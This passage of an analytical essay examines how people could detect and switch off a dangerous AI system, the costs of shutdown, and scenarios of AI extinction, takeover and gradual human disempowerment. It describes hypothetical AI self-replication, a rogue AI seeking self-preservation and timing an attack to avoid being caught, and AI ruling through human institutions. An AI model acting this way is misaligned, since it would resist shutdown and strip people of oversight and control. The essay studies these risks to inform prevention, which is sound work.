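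The researchers wrote the AI agents' spread into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence that agents could spread so far. It does show how uncertainty about the cause can delay or misdirect people's response, even when everyone can see the damage. The players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A government that had prepared these measures could begin them before identifying the attacker.

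### Deciding, and having the authority

Once people suspect that an AI system is dangerous, someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies stopping it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that developers' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. These gaps matter because containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

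Aviation has much clearer rules than AI, but regulators still failed to ground a dangerous aircraft in 2018. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia that October, the American regulator estimated that the type could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, and regulators around the world grounded the type within days. People often act firmly only after a second disaster. That works when the disasters are recoverable, but nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe in time to prevent it.

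People who want to stop a system may also lack the power to do it. The Australian government could complain about the Medicare breach, but the model belonged to an American company, OpenAI. When Australia called on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to attend an inquiry, the company offered to send its chief strategy officer instead, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. Even in the United States, the players in RAND's exercise thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down machines such as drones and robots. It would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad.

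Authority can be unclear inside a single company too. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea in 1988, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the pipelines connected to it, partly because their managers were reluctant to stop production without permission from the shore. The fire killed 167 people. An engineer who sees something alarming at a data centre at night might hesitate for the same reason. Developers could fix this part of the problem at little expense by telling engineers in advance that they may shut the system down.

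### Reaching every copy

A computer can run a model only if it has enough memory to hold the weights. If a model has *N* weights and each takes up *b* bytes, a copy needs at least

*N* × *b* bytes,

and some extra room to work in. Developers rarely reveal the size of their best models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published one, Kimi K2, with about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill about 1,000 gigabytes. The eight GPUs in one of NVIDIA's DGX B200 servers have 1,440 gigabytes between them, so a single server can hold one copy. The best graphics cards for home computers have about 32 gigabytes, and it would take more than 30 of them to hold the same model.

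A model is easiest to switch off when it stays on its developer's own servers. It may be running in several data centres, but the developer knows which ones and can stop them all. A copy could run elsewhere only if the weights left the company and reached similar hardware. Protecting the weights from theft therefore also protects the developer's ability to switch the model off.

Copies spread over many cloud companies and countries would be harder to stop. Each copy would still need a powerful server, which somebody would have to pay for. If a server rents for $30 an hour, a thousand of them cost $720,000 a day. Cloud companies keep records of their customers and can cut them off, so they have a good chance of finding copies once they know what to look for. But they would all have to look, including those in countries whose governments don't trust each other. Several researchers want governments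 to track high-end chips, much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons, and this would make the search quicker.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public and people are running it on their own machines. In 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA model with selected researchers. Someone put the weights online about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests did not get the copies back. Small models of this kind run on an ordinary home computer. The largest need a server that few individuals own, and published models have generally been somewhat less capable than the best private ones. The copies that are hardest to switch off have therefore been the least dangerous so far. This may change as engineers make smaller models more capable. In a few years, a desktop may be able to run a model as capable as one that needs a server today.

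So far, it is people who have copied AI models from one computer to another. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models were getting better, in simplified tests, at the tasks needed to copy themselves to other computers, but judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at the time.

If models ever could do this, delays in noticing would matter much more. Suppose the number of copies doubled every week. After 55 days, the time OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach, one copy would have become about 230. Each would need its own server, so people would have to find 230 servers instead of one. A shortage of hardware would slow the growth long before it reached millions of copies.

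Governments also have some control over electricity. They or their regulators decide which large sites may connect to the grid, and Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. A pause can delay new data centres, but it doesn't turn off the ones already running. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new users of electricity to have equipment that allows them to be cut off in a power emergency. Lawmakers wrote it to prevent blackouts, so using it against a dangerous AI system would require another law or a broad reading of this one.

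Cutting off grid power would also not work for some sites. A data centre with its own gas turbines could keep running, though the authorities could close the gas pipeline. Texas authorities cannot cut off electricity in Virginia or China. If a model ran on thousands of home computers, most people living nearby would not have heard of it, but a government would have to black out whole neighbourhoods to stop it.

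### The last resorts

If copies of the system had spread around the world, governments might consider much more drastic measures. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses three measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes an AI system that threatens people on a huge scale and has spread across the world or soon will.

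The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse could produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But one explosion would produce a field close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take

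15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

explosions. Even then nobody knows how much equipment they would destroy. Metal walls without windows weaken the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid, which people would need in order to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and reply with their own weapons.

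The second option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. One approach would be to stop the companies that run its main networks from directing traffic, but the United States would need control of nearly all of them, and most are probably based abroad. Another would be to shut down the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the servers at the top of that system are based in the United States. This would be more practical, but other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables.

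Vermeer doubts that any of this would hold back a very capable AI system for long. Shutting down the internet would also cause great harm to people, who use it to run hospitals, banks and water supplies. A shutdown could only contain the system, so people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

The third option is to fight AI with AI. One kind of program would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the dangerous system needed, while another would search for copies of that system and delete them. The second kind would have an advantage if its makers gave it whole data centres to run on. Tight restrictions might cause it to lose, but without them people might have two systems out of control. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative.

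He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. This conclusion is reasonable for worldwide emergencies, but the paper doesn't show that people can't switch AI off. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, and says they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where people can identify specific targets. He also assumes that the AI system can survive without human maintainers, which no current system can do. If a current system spread tomorrow, governments could badly damage it by closing the largest data centres.

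### What it costs to switch off

OpenAI's pauses in August and September affected training and internal use, which no hospital or bank relied on. Switching off a model that millions of people use for work would be much more expensive.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Technicians had a fix within hours, though many computers took days to repair. Suddenly switching off an AI model built into as many organisations could be worse, because they might no longer have enough staff who knew how to do the work without it.

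The higher the cost, the more evidence people will want before they act. Suppose that a system is dangerous with probability *p*, that it would do harm *H* if it is, and that switching it off costs *C* whether it is dangerous or not. Switching it off is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

If a system could do $100 billion of harm and a shutdown costs $1 billion, people should shut it down at a 1% chance of danger. If the economy comes to depend on the system and a shutdown costs $40 billion, they should wait until the chance is above 40%, and they may lose weeks by waiting.

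In principle, the disruption from a shutdown shouldn't protect a system that could cause an existential catastrophe, because even a small chance of so much harm would justify almost any disruption. But officials seldom know that they are facing such a catastrophe. They see some odd transactions or an agent that has exceeded its permissions, and they know for certain that a shutdown will close the banks on Monday. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even AI that doesn't surpass people at everything can be difficult to control if it is used widely enough or connected to important decisions.

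Even a program with a terrible record can be hard to give up. The British Post Office was still using an updated version of Horizon in 2025, more than five years after a High Court judge confirmed the software's faults. The updated version was much more reliable, but the Post Office also needed it to run its branches and had not managed to replace it.

Armies may find it hardest to switch a dangerous system off. If a country's drones and supply lines depend on a model, switching it off could leave the country exposed to its enemies. The players in RAND's exercise worried about such exposure even without that dependence, and asked for ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis. Two rival armies might each suspect their own AI systems but refuse to be the first to turn them off.

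Dependence doesn't rise automatically with capability, however, because people choose how to use AI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's AI strategy as agents become part of its economic and social systems. A bank could keep a second model from another company ready to take over, although this would not help if both models had the same fault. Developers can also remove a model's access to tools but let it keep answering questions, which disrupts its users less than losing it. Many hospitals already practise working on paper for when their computers fail. A hospital that also practised working without its AI could justify turning it off on much weaker evidence of danger.

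## Whether an AI that depends on people could still destroy or disempower them

If people failed to switch off a dangerous system in time, its dependence on them might still give it a reason to keep them alive, though not to leave them in charge.

### What it would take to kill everyone

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who also wrote RAND's paper on countering a rogue AI, describes a 2025 study he did with an engineer and a mathematician on how AI might cause human extinction. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation didn't count, because some people would survive it. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to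 kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children.

The team looked first at nuclear war. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and Vermeer thinks some people would most likely survive even if an AI system launched them all. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team reported "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction like this, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). That conclusion applies to existing weapons, and Edward Geist, also of RAND, told a panel, according to The Debrief, that a country could apparently build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it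 wanted to.

Disease worried the team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 people out of 8.2 billion, a pandemic would have to kill more than

1 − 5,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 99.99994%

of them. The true threshold may be lower, since a few thousand survivors scattered over several continents might never meet. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to find and kill them too. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, and could not rule it out.

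Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a "true extinction threat" and a possible counterexample to the team's hypothesis, though the team was unsure what AI would contribute. Somebody would have to run chemical plants on an enormous scale and hide the work from international monitors.

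The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control of physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers, because it would still have survivors to kill after society had collapsed.

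Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also finds it plausible that someone will create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

An AI system does seem to need to run without human maintainers in the pandemic scenario. This seems less necessary in the scenario with the gases, which would go on heating the planet after every computer had stopped, and The Sociable's list of minimum requirements for that scenario doesn't include it. According to the report, a small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. An AI system that stopped halfway might therefore already have done enough to destroy humanity.

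Critics of the study have asked why a hostile system would restrict itself to these three methods, or try to kill everyone directly. Conquerors usually kill only enough people to end resistance. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the army of a country of 9 million soon surrendered. An AI system could likewise take control first, then spend centuries making itself independent before it killed anyone else.

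This is a good reply to the idea that extinction has to come in one overwhelming attack. A system that ruled the world would still need to become self-sufficient to outlive people, but it could order them to build what it lacked. However, the reply depends on the system staying in control, and the Germans lost the Netherlands after five years. It also depends on a system being able to take control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, said that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

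### Why killing everyone could be suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dying within the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would not have won either, because it would probably have doomed itself by killing the people who ran its power stations and made its chips.

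A very intelligent system might expect to learn all this work, but it couldn't be confident without trying. A system with long-term goals would risk everything it hoped to achieve by relying on skills it had never used. If it tested them first, people would have a good chance of noticing. AI Impacts concludes that killing everyone without such tests is closer to murder-suicide than to a sensible way of gaining lasting power.

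However, the system may not have to run the tests itself. If companies automate mines and chip factories to save money, they will spend years finding out which machines can work without people and fixing those that can't. The system could wait for the results without doing anything suspicious.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin considers what such a system would need. Some well-known extinction scenarios rely on nanotechnology, specifically microscopic machines that copy themselves. An AI system could build these quickly and secretly, and they would not need human workers. Turchin describes a scenario in which neither nanotechnology nor superintelligence is possible. An AI system gains power in one country and rules through human puppets. It then builds robots that can operate machinery and make more robots, and attacks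 the rest of the world only when it no longer needs people.

Turchin suggests that the robots might take about a year to build. This is hard to believe, since even factories that doubled their output every year would probably need more than a decade to make enough of them. He also admits that hiding an industry comparable in size to the whole world economy could be difficult.

He mentions another possibility, a world where every household already owns a robot. People would have built the robots openly for their own purposes, and an AI system would only have to take them over. RAND has warned policymakers that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", although it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. A robot that can load a dishwasher can't necessarily repair a turbine, and rival manufacturers would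 not all install the same update. But people would have no particular reason to be alarmed by a new robot factory.

Turchin points out that an AI system without robots could still kill everyone, destroying itself in the process, or rule the world by enslaving people. It would need robots only to survive in a world without people.

### When dependence deters an attack

A simple model can illustrate when a system would rather wait than attack. Suppose that a system is already able to kill everyone, and that its attack would succeed whether it struck now or later. It cares only about its own long-run survival. Let *r* be the chance that it survives without people if it strikes now, and *d* the chance that people stop it while it waits to become self-sufficient. If nobody stops it, it can strike later and be sure of surviving. Its chance of survival is then *r* if it strikes now and 1 − *d* if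 it waits, so it strikes now when

*r* > 1 − *d*.

Suppose *r* is 0.1, so the system has a 10% chance of surviving if it strikes now. If *d* is 0.3, waiting gives it a 70% chance, so it waits. If *d* is 0.95, waiting gives it only a 5% chance, so it strikes now, even though it will probably destroy itself.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how better monitoring, which raises *d*, could backfire. A system that could already kill everyone, and that expected people to catch it soon, would have little to lose by attacking. This risk is a reason to catch dangerous systems before they can do so much damage, and to keep weapons and laboratories out of their reach, rather than to monitor AI systems less.

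Even when deterrence works in this model, it only delays an attack until the system no longer needs people. For current systems *r* is close to zero, so an attack would make sense only if they were almost certain of being caught. As companies automate more of the supply chain, *r* will rise, and people will have to rely on other protections.

The model also leaves out the option of never attacking. Let *s* be the chance that people would keep the system running indefinitely if it left them alone. If *s* is greater than both *r* and 1 − *d*, the system does best by living peacefully with people. In the example where *d* is 0.95, an *s* of 0.2 would be enough. Developers may be able to raise *s*. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, although a system that wanted to keep running might gain little from stored weights.

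### Disasters that dependence would not prevent

Some AI systems might have no reason to keep themselves running. AI Impacts accepts that a system may have no long-term goals, and thinks such a system would have less reason to seek power. But the catastrophe itself could achieve a system's goal. The museum's agent had a reason to stay switched on because it still had letters to transcribe, but a military system whose only goal was to destroy an enemy's army might achieve it in an afternoon, and losing its power supply the next day would not affect its success. AI Impacts points out that some people, too, kill others and then themselves.

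A system that did want to survive might misjudge its chances. In the model, the system acts on its own estimate of *r*. If the true value is 0.01 but the system estimates it at 0.8, it will strike even when *d* is only 0.3. Because it is hard to know whether untested skills will work, a careful system has a reason to wait, but a careless one is more likely to make this kind of error. The system would soon stop running, but it would already have killed people.

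Dependence doesn't deter a person who uses AI to cause mass death either. In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that believed in a coming apocalypse, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The sect had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. So some people have the motive, and lack of skill has helped to limit the harm they do. AI could supply some of that skill, although the mid-2025 models made no clear difference in the trial with laboratory beginners. To cause extinction, a sect that succeeded would still have to reach the isolated communities that Vermeer's team worried about, so misuse is more likely to cause a terrible but recoverable disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki note that in such a case the AI system may work exactly as its makers intended.

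An AI system could also cause a disaster by accident. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. Vermeer's team considered the possibility that governments will bring AI into decisions about nuclear weapons. If an AI system gave a false warning, a less sceptical officer might believe it, and a war could start without anyone having set out to attack people. The system's need for electricity would not make that mistake any less likely. The team judged that such a war would most likely leave survivors, though whether they could rebuild is less certain.

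### Keeping people at work

Rulers often depend on the people they rule. In 1900 about a thousand senior officials, nearly all of them British, governed more than 200 million people in British India. They relied on Indians to grow food, pay taxes, and serve as clerks, police and most of the soldiers. This dependence gave the British a strong reason to keep Indians alive and working, but it didn't give most Indians any say in how the country was run.

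An AI system could try to rule by force in a similar way. AI Impacts accepts that a system might enslave skilled workers, or persuade them perfectly, until it had learned to do their jobs. But it would need nearly all the relevant people to cooperate, across many countries and beliefs, which is much harder than winning over a small group of its choosing. If AI needs tens of millions of workers, as Ajeya Cotra guesses, coercing them all would be a huge task.

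An AI that depends on people would find it easier to pay them than to threaten them, and easier still to leave them in the jobs they already have. An engineer keeps a power station running for a salary and doesn't ask what each customer does with the electricity. If AI systems came to control the companies and ministries that give the orders, perhaps through human owners or officials who always took their advice, the engineer could go on working as before, and she might not know that anything had changed.

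To disempower people while depending on them, an AI would need authority over institutions, and it would have to keep that authority even after people began to suspect what was happening. It would not need robots or self-sufficiency, because people would do the physical work and maintain its hardware.

An AI that needed tens of millions of people would depend on less than 1% of humanity. It would have a reason to protect those people, their families and the people who supplied them, but it might have no such reason to protect anyone else.

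### Losing control without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this need is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

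In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI does more of the work, a smaller share of income will go to workers. Unless governments redistribute income, workers will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits will also have less reason to care whether its citizens are content.

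People could bring this about without wanting it. A company that has staff check every decision may lose business to a rival that lets AI decide. Young people may not train for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers even more reliant on AI. Voters could ask the state to protect their jobs, but the companies that profit from AI can spend some of their profits influencing laws and public opinion. Early signs may also be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

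Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may still be rich, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions that shape the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction.

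For relative disempowerment, AI systems only have to take over the decisions while people go on repairing servers and driving lorries, so neither robots nor self-sufficient AI are needed. Absolute disempowerment of everyone would require much more automation, because an economy that needed human workers would have to feed them.

The argument from dependence is weak against the relative kind. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the result of many AI systems, with no single defining event. There may therefore be no one system to switch off and no obvious moment to do it. Protection would have to come mostly from how societies adopt AI and from making sure that people can still meet their needs.

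States funded by oil partly show what happens when governments no longer depend on taxpayers. Saudi Arabia has long taxed its citizens lightly and given them little say in government. But Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. A government with its own source of money can ignore its citizens more easily, but good institutions can prevent this. Neither country shows what would happen if a government could also do without human soldiers and officials.

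### Whether people could take control back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that increases the risk, such as companies using their profits to gain influence, but not feedback that counteracts it. People who lose their jobs or independence may organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI.

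Laws and politics also differ between countries. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and in China the Communist Party tightly controls how people use AI. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and in different ways, and sometimes to be rolled back. He thinks people are unlikely to slide smoothly into powerlessness, at least without attempts at revolt.

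These are good reasons to doubt that the whole world would lose control together. But the Luddites failed to stop the machines, and the writers won limits on AI partly because the studios still needed them. Strikes work only when somebody needs the strikers' work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. They also argue that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't. A country that kept people in charge might become a refuge, or it might grow poorer and weaker than its neighbours until it gave in. People can vote even if nobody needs their work, so they could still use elections to keep control if they acted while elected governments had real power.

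Resistance might also do harm. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before such systems exist.

Even if people lost control, it would be hard to show that the loss was permanent. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. But the lack of a plan in 2025 doesn't show that people would never find one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI would not by itself disempower people permanently, because they may still be able to replace the systems or change the rules.

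Human tyrannies have often ended because the ruler died or the army changed sides. A government run by AI systems could avoid both, because the systems can be copied and may all share the same goals. But people can also resist by refusing to cooperate. Indians campaigned against British rule by refusing to work for the government or buy British goods, and that rule ended in 1947. If AI systems still needed people to run power stations, those people could refuse too.

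An AI's dependence on human workers therefore does little to stop it from disempowering people, but it gives fairly good reason to doubt that the disempowerment would last. The workers would lose this advantage if they built robots that could replace them, which they might willingly do for pay.
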